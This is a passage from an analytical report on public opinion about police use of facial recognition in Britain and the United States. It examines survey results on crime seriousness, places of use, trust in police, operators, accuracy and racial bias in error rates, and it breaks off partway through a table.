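A later question is more informative because "never" was one of four ordinary answers. The Home Office asked how acceptable the camera van would be in high-crime and low-crime areas. Only 3% said "never" for high-crime areas, so more than half of the original 8% must have changed their answer. People at the other end of the scale were hardly more consistent. Although 24% had called live cameras "always acceptable", only 14% said so for low-crime areas.

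The original scenario may simply have been too vague, which is a simpler explanation than weak principles. It mentioned a suspect but no offence, so respondents had to imagine one. Someone who pictured a van looking for shoplifters could answer "never" and later accept the same van in a hunt for a murderer without contradicting themselves. The Home Office asked everyone the general question first, but a pollster could test this explanation by asking a random half of the sample about specific offences first.

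People who accept live cameras in murder cases may not accept the vans that police actually use, because those vans, according to POST, look for suspects wanted by the police or the courts, not only murder suspects.

### Places and local crime

The Home Office also asked respondents to tick the places where a live camera van would be acceptable.

| Place | Acceptable |
|---|---|
| Airports | 81% |
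| Riots | 79% |
| Train and bus stations | 70% |
| Large sporting events | 68% |
| Large performances, such as concerts | 66% |
| Protests and demonstrations | 64% |
| Shopping centres and high streets | 61% |
| Festivals and carnivals | 55% |
| Public parks | 45% |
| Hospitals | 44% |
| Schools | 38% |
| Around places of worship | 38% |
| Residential streets | 37% |

People accepted facial recognition more in crowded or risky places than in everyday ones. Habit probably also raises acceptance at airports, where travellers already expect to show their faces and documents. Kugler asked Americans to choose between a facial recognition terminal and a human officer at airport customs. Three-quarters chose the terminal if the queue for the officer was 25 minutes long, and a smaller majority chose it even when there was no queue. Only about a third preferred facial recognition for checking in at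 a public hospital or filing taxes, where it is less familiar, though some of the others may still have been comfortable with it.

The low figures in the table don't measure opposition, because respondents ticked the places they thought acceptable, and someone who left a box blank may have objected, had no view or skipped it. Responses to another of the Home Office's lists suggest that this format could matter a lot. Only 23% ticked "it makes me personally feel safer" as a benefit of police facial recognition. But when pollsters asked directly about vans on people's local high street, 54% said they would feel safer and 13% less safe, according to Ipsos' *Public back the use of facial recognition for safer streets*. That poll, of 970 adults in England and Wales in February 2026, also found that 64% supported a government plan for 40 new vans in town centres and high-crime areas, while 17%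 opposed it. So most people don't seem to mind having a van nearby, at least on a shopping street.

In the Home Office survey, acceptance of live cameras varied greatly with the level of local crime. 45% of respondents said the cameras were always acceptable in high-crime areas, and 14% said the same for low-crime areas. Including those who answered "usually", the figures were 79% and 36%. Respondents rated both kinds of area in the same grid, which may have encouraged them to contrast the two. The figure for high-crime areas is still credible, because the ICO found that a similar share, 74%, were comfortable with police using facial recognition to locate suspects there.

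The government's plans partly follow these preferences. The 40 vans are meant to find violent and sexual offenders in high-crime areas, according to POST. They will also extend live facial recognition beyond the 13 police forces, out of 43 in England and Wales, that were using it in March 2026. In South London, police installed the first permanent cameras in October 2025. The Home Office asked only about vans, which stay in a place temporarily, so the answers may not apply to fixed cameras.

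#### Protests

London's Metropolitan Police first used live facial recognition at a protest in May 2026, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* (2026). British surveys the year before suggested that most people would accept this. The Home Office's figure was 64%, and the ICO found that 63% were comfortable with the police monitoring crowds at protests. But 19% were uncomfortable, the highest share for any of the six police uses the ICO asked about.

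American survey results on protests conflict. Boudreaux and colleagues found that 33% supported identifying people at protests and 39% opposed it, but Pew Research Center's *How Black Americans view the use of face recognition technology by police* reports that majorities across racial and ethnic groups favour police using the technology to monitor protests. One possible reason is that Boudreaux and colleagues asked about the US government, while Pew asked about the police. "Identifying" people also implies recording who attended, which "monitoring" does not. The British surveys were also about police use, so they do not show that Britons are more accepting of the technology at protests than Americans.

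### One suspect or everyone in the crowd

People appear to judge a face search more by whom it is looking for than by how many others it scans. In Kugler's first study, 68.5% of respondents were comfortable with a live search for one car thief, even though they had read that it would use every public camera in the city, including those on buses, in parks and on street corners. That was only 3.3 points fewer than for identifying the same thief from a single picture. By comparison, 53.9% were comfortable with a live scan of a marathon crowd for anyone with an outstanding warrant, though it would check the faces of far fewer innocent people.

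Comfort was lowest when no suspect was involved. Fewer than 40% were comfortable with a city using facial recognition to identify the audience of a free show in a park and later send them flyers and requests for donations. The same was true of identifying people who entered Alcoholics Anonymous meetings and of a mayor identifying people at an opponent's rallies. These results support Kugler's conclusion that people reject casual monitoring of public places. But people were more comfortable with the city-wide search for the car thief, which also covered public parks, so they object to being identified in a park for no good reason more than to cameras scanning parks.

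Boudreaux and colleagues found a similar contrast. In their survey, 61% supported screening large public events for suspected terrorists, but 33% supported identifying people in public spaces "such as parks or stadiums". In Britain, the ICO found that people were least comfortable with live cameras when the police could put them anywhere without giving a reason. A Londoner in one of its focus groups said it would not feel fair "if it's just random or wherever they feel like it".

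In August 2023, Kugler tested how far this tolerance extends with 642 adults, who were more liberal and better educated than those in the first study. Each read about either a murder or a car theft and rated how comfortable they were with three things a detective might do with the suspect's picture: identify the suspect, find their current location, or map their movements over the past week. Average comfort on the four-point scale was 2.94 for identification, 2.84 for current location and 2.83 for the week's movements. The gap between identification and the other two is small but larger than chance would explain, and the pattern was the same for both crimes.

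A week of tracking bothered people no more than a single location, which is surprising because a week's movements could reveal a person's religion, friends and doctor. Earlier research that Kugler cites found the same for GPS tracking, although most people in that research thought both were unacceptable. The new study's wording may have hidden some of the difference. It still described the software as using a "live feed" in the week-long search, so some readers may not have realised that the city would have to store footage of everyone.

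### Is purpose the strongest predictor?

Purpose affects acceptance. *Face Recognition* (2024), a paper on when the technology is proportionate, describes a study in which participants rated 35 uses. Two were nearly identical descriptions of tracking people at a public event, but only one included the purpose, "public safety and law enforcement". Participants were more comfortable with that one and thought it more useful. In earlier research by Kugler, 58.9% of Americans were comfortable with a shop using facial recognition to spot known shoplifters, and 25.8% with a shop using it for targeted advertising. The operator was a shop in both cases, so the type of operator can't explain the gap.

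Purpose may also matter more than the technology. Boudreaux and colleagues asked about the same kinds of use for facial recognition, licence plate readers, mobile phone location data and risk assessment software, and got similar answers for all four.

Most of these studies vary the use and little else, however, so they cannot show that purpose matters more than who is answering. A rough calculation from Kugler's first study suggests that purpose matters less. People who were comfortable with one scenario tended to be comfortable with the others. The reported reliability of the 15 ratings (Cronbach's alpha of 0.925) implies an average correlation of about 0.45 between any two of them, so nearly half of the variation in answers to a single scenario reflects how comfortable each person is with government facial recognition in general. Differences between scenarios account for less than half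 as much variation as this general attitude does. Some people may tick similar boxes all the way down a questionnaire, which would exaggerate the role of attitude, but the gap between the two effects is wide.

Facial recognition can win majority acceptance for one purpose and only minority acceptance for another, but the people most opposed to it remain less comfortable than others with almost every use.

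Demographics explain little of this general attitude. In Kugler's study, race and gender had no detectable effect on comfort, but people who believed more strongly in obeying authority were more comfortable. In *Understanding Attitudes Toward Police Surveillance* (Conrey and Haney, 2024), a study of 131 students and 299 online participants in the United States, acceptance was higher among people with authoritarian views on criminal justice, users of consumer surveillance technology, and people who accepted surveillance by companies. The study also measured fear of crime, which was not among the factors linked to acceptance. Steinacker and colleagues likewise found no significant link between seeing crime as a national problem and accepting facial recognition. Worrying about crime in general seems to affect people's answers much less than the seriousness of the crime under investigation does.

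Privacy may be the other main predictor of support. *Public perceptions about the police's use of facial recognition technologies*, a reanalysis of a Pew survey of 5,307 Americans, found that privacy considerations and familiarity with the technology were critical to explaining attitudes. In *Facial Recognition Technology in Policing*, Miethe, Dudinskaya and colleagues (2025) asked a national sample of American adults about several police activities. Beliefs about privacy and public safety both influenced support, but the effect of privacy concerns depended on how far people trusted the police and differed between high-profile policing and "order maintenance", the policing of minor disorder.

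So no single figure can describe how much privacy concerns reduce support. Privacy concerns seem to matter least for the most serious crimes, since British respondents who had said "never" most often made exceptions for murder and terrorism.

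## Whom do people trust to run it?

People judge a facial recognition system partly by who operates it. *Public attitudes towards the use of automatic facial recognition technology* (Ritchie, Cartledge and colleagues, 2021) compared attitudes to its use by the police, the government and private companies. In mid-2019 the researchers held two focus groups each in Britain, Australia and China, with 58 people in all. Participants in every country tended to think that their own government was good and would use the technology responsibly, but worried about governments elsewhere. One Australian felt more comfortable with it at home, where they considered the justice system fair, than in China, which they thought was becoming an "authoritarian police state". A Chinese participant thought that "our country may be okay" but that the technology could deepen bias in the American justice system.

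In six focus groups, people in each country exempted their own government from the worries they had about other governments. This suggests that trust in an operator is partly loyalty, but six focus groups cannot show how common this attitude is.

### Police, governments and companies

Ritchie and colleagues then surveyed 1,001 people in Australia, 1,107 in Britain and 1,016 in the United States between 28 December 2019 and 29 January 2020. They had hoped to include China but could not reach people there through their recruitment websites. Respondents were volunteers, most of them paid about a pound for ten minutes' work, so the results do not represent any of the three countries. The scale ran from 1 to 6 with no middle option, so undecided respondents had to lean one way, and the researchers counted 4, 5 and 6 as agreement.

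| Use (average of the three countries) | Police | Government | Private companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for people who have committed a crime | 89% | 80% | not asked |
| Searching for missing people | 86% | 80% | not asked |
| Searching for people whether or not they have committed a crime | 30% | 28% | not asked |
| Tracking citizens | 25% | 26% | 17% |

It made little difference whether the police or the government ran the search. Agreement was eight points lower for the government than for the police when the target was an offender, and about the same for both when the target was everybody. The purpose mattered much more. Agreement with police use was 64 points lower for tracking citizens than for searching for offenders. For "day-to-day policing", which names no target, it was between the two, at 42%.

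Companies did worse, as in the four-country survey by Kostka and colleagues. No more than 37% agreed with any of the company uses on the list, which included blacklisting people who had behaved antisocially (37%) and sharing data with other businesses to do so (32%). But the researchers asked about only one use, tracking citizens, for all three operators, and there the gap between companies and the police was eight points. Companies may have done worse partly because respondents disliked blacklists.

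The countries differed more on trust.

| Share of respondents | Australia | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the police to use it responsibly | 60% | 63% | 53% |
| Trust the government to | 44% | 42% | 43% |
| Trust private companies to | 12% | 13% | 27% |
| Agree with police tracking citizens | 20% | 24% | 32% |
| Agree with the government tracking citizens | 19% | 24% | 35% |
| Agree with companies tracking citizens | 10% | 13% | 28% |
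| Comfortable with police searching for people on a watchlist | 78% | 79% | 71% |
| Comfortable with police searching for people not on one | 21% | 19% | 27% |

Americans trusted the police less than Britons and Australians did, but were more willing to let the police, the government or a company track citizens. Careless answers may explain part of this odd combination. The whole American sample came from MTurk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, but only part of the British and Australian samples did. The researchers discarded a set of answers from India, also collected on MTurk, because they doubted its quality and consistency. Somebody who clicks at random on a six-point scale will "agree" half the time, which pulls every percentage towards 50. The American figures are closer to 50 than the British and Australian ones in every row of the table except trust in government, which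 was nearly the same in all three countries.

If a quarter of the Americans had clicked at random and the rest had answered like Britons and Australians, that would produce more than half of the gap on tracking by companies and nearly all of the gap on watchlists, but only about a third of the gap in trust in the police. A quarter is probably too high, because the researchers screened out careless respondents and cite research suggesting that MTurk users' answers about privacy represent Americans quite well. Lower American trust in the police therefore looks real. Americans' greater openness to companies also looks real, since Kostka and colleagues found it in a different sample. Americans' greater tolerance of tracking needs confirming.

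In all three countries, acceptance was more common than trust. On average, 89% agreed with police searches for offenders, but 58% trusted the police to use the technology responsibly. So at least 30% of respondents agreed with the searches without trusting the police to use the technology responsibly. For the government, the figure is at least 37%. The trust figures may be too high, because respondents had just read that police must hold images lawfully and that the images must be accurate.

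Respondents also picked reasons for their answers from a list. Those who trusted an operator most often chose the security of society and the belief that the operator would behave ethically. "I generally trust the police" was also a common reason, so some people trust the police to use facial recognition because they trust the police in general. Those who did not trust an operator most often chose fear that their data would be misused, in all three countries and for all three operators.

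### Local and national agencies

Ritchie and colleagues asked each person about every operator, so respondents could see the comparison and may have exaggerated their preferences. Schiff, Schiff and colleagues avoided this in *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government* by assigning the operator at random. Between November 2021 and January 2022, 4,198 Americans each read one of eight short descriptions of a law enforcement agency considering a new AI tool. The researchers had published their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance, which limits how much they could select favorable results afterwards.

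The descriptions differed in three ways. The agency was either the respondent's local sheriff's office or the FBI, the national investigative agency. The tool either predicted where crime was likely, so the agency could send officers there, or reviewed the agency's own cases for signs of officer misconduct. Half of the descriptions added that the agency lacked the resources and in-house expertise to use the tool fully but hoped to have them in future. Every description mentioned critics who argued that such systems may make errors and violate privacy. Respondents then rated, from 1 to 5, their support for the plan, their trust in the agency to use the tool responsibly, their willingness to pay more tax for it, and their willingness to share personal data to improve it.

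Only the choice of agency had a clear overall effect. Trust was 0.27 points higher for the sheriff than for the FBI, willingness to pay tax 0.14 points higher and willingness to share data 0.12 points higher. Support was only 0.07 points higher for the sheriff, which could be chance (p = 0.066). It was slightly below the middle of the scale for both agencies, at 2.84 for the sheriff and 2.76 for the FBI. Even the largest difference, on trust, is small, at about a quarter of a standard deviation.

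Schiff and colleagues attribute the preference to closeness, because local officers know the community and deal with it more often. But people's views of the FBI and of sheriffs could explain the result just as well. Most sheriffs are Republicans, and the extra trust in them came largely from Republican respondents, while strong Democrats trusted the FBI slightly more. An experiment comparing city police with state police would test closeness better, because neither has the FBI's political reputation.

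The type of tool made no difference on average, although the researchers had expected people to prefer AI that watches police officers to AI that directs policing of the public. They conclude that people seem to care who uses AI but may not care about its purposes or targets. That conclusion goes too far, because they compared only two purposes, neither of which involved a particular crime, and because Republicans and Democrats leaned in opposite directions, which would partly cancel out in the average. When Ritchie and colleagues held the operator constant, agreement varied by up to 64 points depending on the purpose.

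Third, and most surprisingly, agencies that admitted they lacked the expertise to use the tool fully got about as much support and trust as agencies that made no such admission, and it made no difference whether the agency was the FBI or a sheriff's office. Some readers may have taken the admission as a sign of honesty, which would have offset their doubts. Even so, an agency seems to lose little public support by adopting AI before it is ready, which Schiff and colleagues see as an obstacle to accountability.

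Londoners also seem to judge how well the police use technology separately from whether they should use it. In *London and technology poll June 2026* (2026), by the Police Foundation, a British policing think tank, 34% said criminals were better than the police at using technology, 19% said the police were better and 31% thought the two evenly matched. More Londoners opposed the police using AI "generally" (40%) than supported it (33%), yet at least 60% supported almost every specific use in the poll, such as linking crimes or identifying repeat offenders. In the think tank's *Focus groups on policing and technology June 2026* (2026), participants repeatedly tried to separate the work of frontline officers from problems of funding, management and the courts. This may help explain the poll results, because people who blame a force's failings on a lack of money may see no reason to deny it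 new tools.

### Trust in the police

The Home Office survey of England and Wales asked respondents how much they trusted the police and whether they supported facial recognition in policing.

| Trust in the police | Respondents | Support facial recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Completely | 298 | 81% |
| Somewhat | 2,386 | 72% |
| Not very much | 900 | 46% |
| Not at all | 306 | 30% |

Support falls by 51 points from the top of the table to the bottom, much more than it varied across the countries in the 2019 survey. The steepest drop, 26 points, is between people who trust the police somewhat and those who do not trust them very much.

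However, distrust does not usually mean opposition. Among people who did not trust the police at all, 39% opposed facial recognition, 30% supported it, and 31% took no side. This group had only 306 people, so the nine-point lead for opposition could be due to chance. About a fifth of all supporters had little or no trust in the police. Some of them may want the technology because they think the police are failing to catch criminals, but the published results do not include their reasons.

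The Metropolitan Police's own survey shows a similar pattern in London, where the force makes heavy use of live facial recognition. In late 2022, people who disagreed that the force was an organisation they could trust were around 25 points less likely to support the technology, according to figures on the London Datastore, a public data website.

The ICO survey compared trust with other beliefs. Overall, 63% of its respondents were comfortable with police use of facial recognition and 18% were uncomfortable.

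| Belief | Comfortable, if the belief is favourable | Comfortable, if unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Whether society benefits from police use | 82% | 11% |
| Whether the technology is accurate | 83% | 30% |
| Whether it is a helpful and necessary tool for public safety | 74% | 22% |
| General view of the police | 81% | 34% |
| Whether it infringes civil liberties and privacy | 80% | 56% |

The first row is the least informative, because believing that society benefits from police facial recognition is nearly the same as being comfortable with it, and only 9% of respondents disagreed that society benefits. The 47-point gap in the row on general views of the police is more informative, because those views are separate from comfort with facial recognition.

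In its summary, the ICO lists concerns about civil liberties, privacy and over-reliance on the technology as the strongest predictors of discomfort, but its figures do not support this for civil liberties, which has the smallest gap in the table. More than half of the people who thought facial recognition infringed civil liberties were comfortable with it anyway. Each of the five comparisons covers only one belief, so they cannot show which beliefs would still predict discomfort after accounting for the others.

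Comfort did not differ significantly between people who had reported a crime, people with an arrest or conviction, and people who had never dealt with the justice system. Some of these groups were small (the smallest had 86 people), so the survey could have missed moderate differences.

Trust in a police force is also different from trust in each of its officers. In the ICO's focus groups, people worried about "bad apples" who might misuse operator-initiated checks. One participant did not know what officers would do with their phones in their spare time, and a participant in a group of Muslim women wanted more than one officer present. These checks are the least popular use of the technology, perhaps also because a single officer decides whom to photograph. After respondents read a description of the checks, including a promise that the phone would not save the image, discomfort rose slightly,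 from 17% to 20%, so the promise did not reassure people much. The later explanation of when officers may use the checks reassured them more, perhaps because it described limits on the officer's choice.

*Predictors of public support for AI in policing* (Guler, Kula and Boke, 2026) surveyed 583 people in three north-eastern US states. It used structural equation modelling to combine answers to related questions into underlying attitudes, then estimate how each attitude related to support when the others stayed constant. Confidence in law enforcement predicted support for police AI. So did support for police funding, knowledge of AI, positive feelings about AI and behavioural attitudes towards it. What people thought about AI, as distinct from what they felt, did not predict support, and neither did their media use.

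This can be true even though the ICO found that comfort was far higher among people who thought facial recognition accurate. If people who think well of AI also feel good about it, any effect of their beliefs may appear in the model as an effect of their feelings. The two studies also asked about different beliefs, one about AI in general and the other about the accuracy of a police camera.

### Why legitimacy might matter

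Bradford and colleagues give the fullest explanation of the link. They analysed a survey of 1,092 Londoners carried out for the London Policing Ethics Panel's 2019 report on live facial recognition. Just under 60% found police use of the technology acceptable, according to LSE's *Support for increased police powers depends on public trust* (2020).

Their explanation draws on the American psychologist Tom Tyler's procedural justice theory, which holds that people judge an authority mainly by how fairly it makes decisions and treats people, and less by the results it gets. An officer who stops someone politely, explains why and listens to the answer gives that person reason to trust that the police mean well. With enough trust, people come to see the police as legitimate, meaning that they believe the police share their values and have a right to their powers. This is called descriptive legitimacy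 because it describes what people believe, and it does not establish that the police really have that right. People who hold these beliefs then let the police decide which powers they need, including new ones.

In the London data, concern about privacy was the main factor in whether people accepted live facial recognition. Trust and, above all, legitimacy seemed to weaken this concern. In a blog post about the study, Yesberg, Jackson and Bradford say that legitimacy may "allay or possibly circumvent" worries about privacy. If it allays them, people who see the police as legitimate think the cameras will intrude less. If it circumvents them, these people see the same intrusion but accept it because they think the decision belongs to the police. The ICO's figures suggest that the second process is common, because many people thought the technology infringed civil liberties but were still comfortable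 with it. This process also fits the ICO's finding that 36% of people with a positive view of the police disagreed that the police should have to tell the public when and where they use live cameras, compared with 16% of people with a negative view.

Judgements about the police predicted acceptance much better than worry about crime did. Yesberg and colleagues infer that trust in the people using the technology matters more than what they use it for. This inference is doubtful because general worry about crime is a poor measure of what a person thinks of a particular use.

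The theory also does not easily explain why support is so high. Bradford, Weirich and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,484 people in England, Scotland and Wales for *Public confidence in the police*. Few thought the police met minimum standards that members of the public had helped to define, and police legitimacy appeared to be low. In the same year, 64% of people in the Home Office survey supported police facial recognition. Legitimacy may well raise support, but most people evidently do not need to think highly of the police to accept the technology.

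### Which comes first?

All this British evidence comes from surveys that measured trust and acceptance at the same time. Trust could produce acceptance, as Bradford and colleagues propose, but a general attitude to authority could also produce both, or the technology could change how much people trust the police.

The American experiment is the best evidence that trust itself affects support, because each person read about a randomly chosen agency. Replacing the FBI with a sheriff raised trust by 0.27 points and support by 0.07. If support rose only because trust did, each extra point of trust added about a quarter of a point of support, though with sampling error the effect could be anywhere from zero to a little over half a point. Willingness to pay tax rose by half as much as trust, but people may prefer to fund a local agency for other reasons, such as keeping the money in their own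 area. Trust therefore probably increases acceptance somewhat, but a police force that won over its critics would probably gain less than the 51 points between the top and bottom of the Home Office table.

A general attitude to authority probably accounts for some of the rest. In the studies by Kugler and by Conrey and Haney, Americans with more authoritarian attitudes were more accepting of surveillance. People who think authority deserves respect are likely to say both that they trust the police and that the police should have the cameras. Guler and colleagues found that support for police funding predicted support for police AI even after controlling for confidence in the police, as one would expect if a broader pro-police outlook influenced all three. Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by following the same people over several years. If a scandal lowered trust in one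 force, and support for facial recognition then fell in that force's area but not elsewhere, a lifelong attitude to authority could not explain the drop.

Procedural justice theory predicts such a fall. Yesberg and colleagues note that bad encounters with officers damage trust much more than good encounters build it. The ICO survey found no difference between people with and without experience of the justice system, but this is not good evidence against the theory because the survey did not record how the police had treated them. Its category of people who had reported a crime would include both burglary victims whom officers helped and those they ignored.

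There is some evidence that technology can reduce trust. Schiff and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Merola and colleagues on licence plate readers, cameras that record passing vehicles' number plates. Among people who already had high trust in the police, merely mentioning the readers lowered the trust they expressed. Their trust had more room to fall than to rise, which may exaggerate the effect, and a drop measured minutes after reading about a camera might not last. If it did, a new tool could reduce the trust that had led people to accept it. Yesberg and colleagues describe a similar spiral in which police who lack public trust turn to more intrusive powers, which reduces trust further.

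In Britain, police use of live facial recognition has not visibly had this effect. In each of the four UK nations, 60% to 64% of people told the ICO they were comfortable with police facial recognition, although forces in England and Wales had used live cameras and those in Scotland had not. In Wales, where police have used the cameras at large events, 40% were very comfortable with that use, compared with 34% in England and 33% in Scotland. The ICO suggests that seeing the technology used may make people more comfortable with it. But South Wales Police may have chosen events where few people would object. Most people in England and Wales have also never knowingly passed a camera van, so their opinions cannot yet be based on much experience of the cameras.

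## Do accuracy and racial bias change people's minds?

In the ICO survey, people who thought facial recognition was accurate were far more comfortable with police using it than people who thought it was inaccurate. If believing it is accurate makes people comfortable, news of errors should reduce support and better software should raise it. But few respondents can have judged its accuracy from experience, and those who already like the technology may simply assume that it works. Survey experiments can separate the two explanations, but it isn't obvious what to tell participants about errors, because no single number describes a system's accuracy.

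### Why one accuracy figure misleads

A facial recognition search can miss someone who is in the database or return a match for someone who is not. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of a test of the Police National Database tool reports that the tool found the right person in over 99% of searches when that person was in the database. This figure covers only the first kind of error. Software that returned every face in the database for every search would score 100%, so the figure doesn't measure the tool's overall accuracy.

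The National Physical Laboratory (2023) had earlier tested different software, from NEC, for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. According to StopWatch, that software found the right person every time in retrospective and operator-initiated searches, with no significant difference by gender or ethnicity. These results also don't show how often the software returned a match when it should have returned none.

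This is measured by the false positive identification rate, the share of searches for people who are not in the database that still return a match. The rate depends first on the match threshold. Raising the threshold reduces wrong matches but increases missed suspects, so a reported result is incomplete unless it gives both error rates and the threshold.

The size of the database matters just as much. Suppose that, at a given threshold, the photographs of two different people have a one-in-a-billion chance of scoring as a match. If that chance is *p* and the database holds *N* images, the chance of at least one wrong match is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, which is close to *N* times *p* when the result is small. For a watchlist of 10,000 faces, that comes to one search in 100,000. For the roughly 19 million custody images in the Police National Database, it comes to about one in 53, with the same software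 and the same threshold. (The formula treats every comparison as independent. Real databases contain relatives and several pictures of the same person, so it is only a guide.)

The chance of a wrong match also differs between groups. If the software tends to give photos of two different Black women a higher similarity score than photos of two different white men, a single threshold will produce more wrong matches for Black women. An average over everyone tested can hide this difference, especially if most of them are white.

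### The test of the police database

The National Physical Laboratory tested the Police National Database tool, made by Cognitec, and the Home Office published the results on 4 December 2025. The technology news site DIGIT reported that, at a lower threshold, the false positive identification rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. For Black women it was 9.9%.

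| Person searched for (not in the database) | False positive identification rate | Searches with a wrong match, per 1,000 | Roughly one search in |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 0.4 | 2,500 |
| Asian | 4.0% | 40 | 25 |
| Black | 5.5% | 55 | 18 |
| Black women | 9.9% | 99 | 10 |

The error rate for Black people, 5.5%, is nearly 140 times the 0.04% rate for white people. That multiple is uncertain, because a rate as low as 0.04% is based on very few errors unless the test is very large, but the difference between 0.4 and 55 wrong results per 1,000 is still far too large to dismiss. Since the 5.5% is an average over men and women, the rate for Black men must have been well below it, and most of the errors involved Black women.

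How often a reported match is wrong depends on one more thing, which is how many of the people the police search for are in the database at all. Suppose officers run 1,000 searches for Black suspects, of whom only 100 have a custody image. The tool finds 99 of those. Of the other 900 searches, about 50 return somebody anyway, so a third of all the searches that produce a match produce only a wrong one. If 600 of the 1,000 suspects have a custody image, the proportion drops below 4%. For white suspects it is under half a percent even in the first case. (These sums assume that the tool finds 99% of the people who are in the database, whatever their ethnicity and at this lower threshold.)

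#### The Home Office's response

The ministry's summary contains none of these rates. In it, the ministry acknowledges that, at the setting police use, the tool is more likely to wrongly include people from some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". In its *Equalities impact assessment* (2025), the Home Office accepts that the tool could indirectly discriminate by sex, race and age, but argues that the benefits to policing and public safety justify any "marginal impact".

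"Marginal" understates a hundredfold difference in error rates. The Home Office's better argument is that a wrong match need not harm anyone, because the software makes no decisions. A trained operator compares the pictures, an investigating officer checks them again, and the officer must then find other evidence before acting. After the test, the police reissued their training and guidance on these checks. The Home Office also asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, which inspects police forces, to examine how well the checks worked.

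The inspectors reported in November 2026 that some investigators did not know a match was only intelligence and needed further enquiries, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage. Some acted on possible matches without enough checking, and in a small number of cases officers relied on them too heavily. Operators had also uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces. The inspectors found that the software was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Human checks must catch many errors, but on this evidence they are not reliable enough to make the bias harmless.

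Other public bodies reacted more sharply than the Home Office. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that the ICO had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and the police. The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, said it seemed clear that the police had deployed the technology without adequate safeguards.

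*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that forces knew the system was biased and successfully lobbied to use it anyway, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. Their complaint has some basis, because changes that remove wrong matches can also remove some right ones. Investigators notice when they get fewer leads, but the people whom the tool would have flagged wrongly have no comparable way to notice or complain.

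The Home Office has since bought replacement software from another company, Idemia, for a new national matching service. The ministry's *Summary* (2025) of the laboratory's test of that software reports that it can search with high accuracy at settings where performance does not vary significantly between groups. The ministry's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published in November, describes a new algorithm, presumably the same one, as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias". Police forces will be able to adopt it from 2027. Neither document includes error rates for any group.

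"Without bias" is a stronger claim than the ministry's earlier description of the test supports. The test found no significant variation at some settings, but the police can consider changing the settings nationally as operational policy, and they have already shown a preference for more matches. "No significant variation" also means only that the test could not distinguish any differences from chance, which is more likely when errors are rare and the test is small. The same caution applies to the software in the live camera vans, for which the Home Office reports no statistically significant differences by gender, age or ethnicity "at the settings they use".

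### What happens when people read about errors

In December 2018 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, made an early attempt to measure how accuracy affects opinion. It asked 3,151 American internet users whether police should be allowed to use facial recognition to help find suspects if the software was right a given share of the time. The center used the results to argue against restrictive regulation.

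| Software is right | Agree | Disagree | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 39% | 32% | 29% |
| 90% of the time | 47% | 25% | 28% |
| 100% of the time | 59% | 16% | 25% |

Support was 20 points higher for the most accurate version than for the least accurate, and opposition was half as high. Accuracy evidently matters to many people when a pollster tells them about it. But no laboratory measure corresponds to "right 80 percent of the time". The British police tool finds the right person more than 99% of the time, but at a lower threshold it also returns a wrong match for one in ten Black women who are not in the database. Respondents would probably react differently to those two figures.

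The poll is also old, and its percentages are hypothetical, so it measures what people say about an imagined system. A better test gives people real information about the technology and then asks about particular uses.

#### Good news or bad news

Kugler tested this in his second study, in January 2023, with a sample of 608 American adults that matched the census by age and sex. Each person read one of three short descriptions, assigned at random. The first described facial recognition as highly accurate with good photographs and improving over time. The other two described it as having trouble with poor photographs and particular problems with women and ethnic minorities. Both also cited continuing problems found in government tests, but one mentioned false negatives, where the software misses the person, and the other mentioned false positives, where it matches the wrong person. All the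 statements were true, but each description left out whatever conflicted with it. Respondents had to stay on the page for at least 20 seconds, and the text remained in view while they answered two questions about it.

The descriptions changed what people believed. Only 3% of those who had read the good news rated facial recognition "not very effective", compared with about a quarter of those who had read either version of the bad news. Respondents then rated five uses from the first study: entry checks at a high school, identifying a car thief, and live searches of a marathon crowd, an airport and a whole city for a missing child. Those who had read the good news were more comfortable with all five, but most people who had read the bad news were still comfortable with most of them.

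In *What Does the Public Think About Government Use of Facial Recognition?*, Kugler (2024) calls the difference relatively small. The share of the variation in answers that the descriptions accounted for (eta squared) ranged from 1.7% for the high school to 3.4% for the marathon. However, an effect tends to look smaller as a share of variation than it would in a poll. If the two negative descriptions had about the same effect, these figures imply a gap of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations between good and bad news. For a use that 70% of people would otherwise accept, support would fall by roughly 10 to 15 percentage points.

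A change of 10 to 15 points matters, since it is larger than the effect of changing the crime from murder to car theft in Kugler's first study. But it is the difference between people who read a one-sided positive account and people who read a one-sided negative one, so someone who reads bad news after hearing nothing would probably move less. In the first study, where respondents had read nothing about accuracy, comfort mostly fell between the levels in those two groups. Bad news is most likely to end majority support for a use when the majority is small. The marathon search had only a bare majority to begin with, and the descriptions changed support for it the most.

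Kugler concludes that people would not reject facial recognition wholesale even if they were persuaded that it is substantially flawed. His experiment does not quite establish this, because it persuaded only a minority. About three-quarters of the people who read about the problems still did not choose "not very effective". They kept their confidence in the technology and so kept most of their comfort with it. Their comfort would presumably have fallen further if they had come to believe that the technology did not work, as they might after a long run of publicised failures.

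People also had difficulty telling the two kinds of error apart. When Kugler asked what the government tests had found, 59% of those who had read about false positives and 39% of those who had read about false negatives chose the right answer. Most of the mistakes came from confusing one kind of error with the other. People's comfort hardly depended on which kind they had read about, though false positives caused slightly more discomfort for two of the five uses. A police force therefore gets little guidance from public opinion on where to set its threshold.

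#### News about racial bias

Another American experiment addressed racial bias more directly. In February 2021, a researcher recruited 500 people through MTurk and kept 496 after removing suspicious responses. The sample had roughly equal numbers of Democrats, Republicans and people who were neither. All read a neutral description of facial recognition. A randomly chosen 235 also read that several studies had found higher error rates for racial minorities, which could harm marginalised groups.

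| Average answer | Neutral description only | With the message about bias | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
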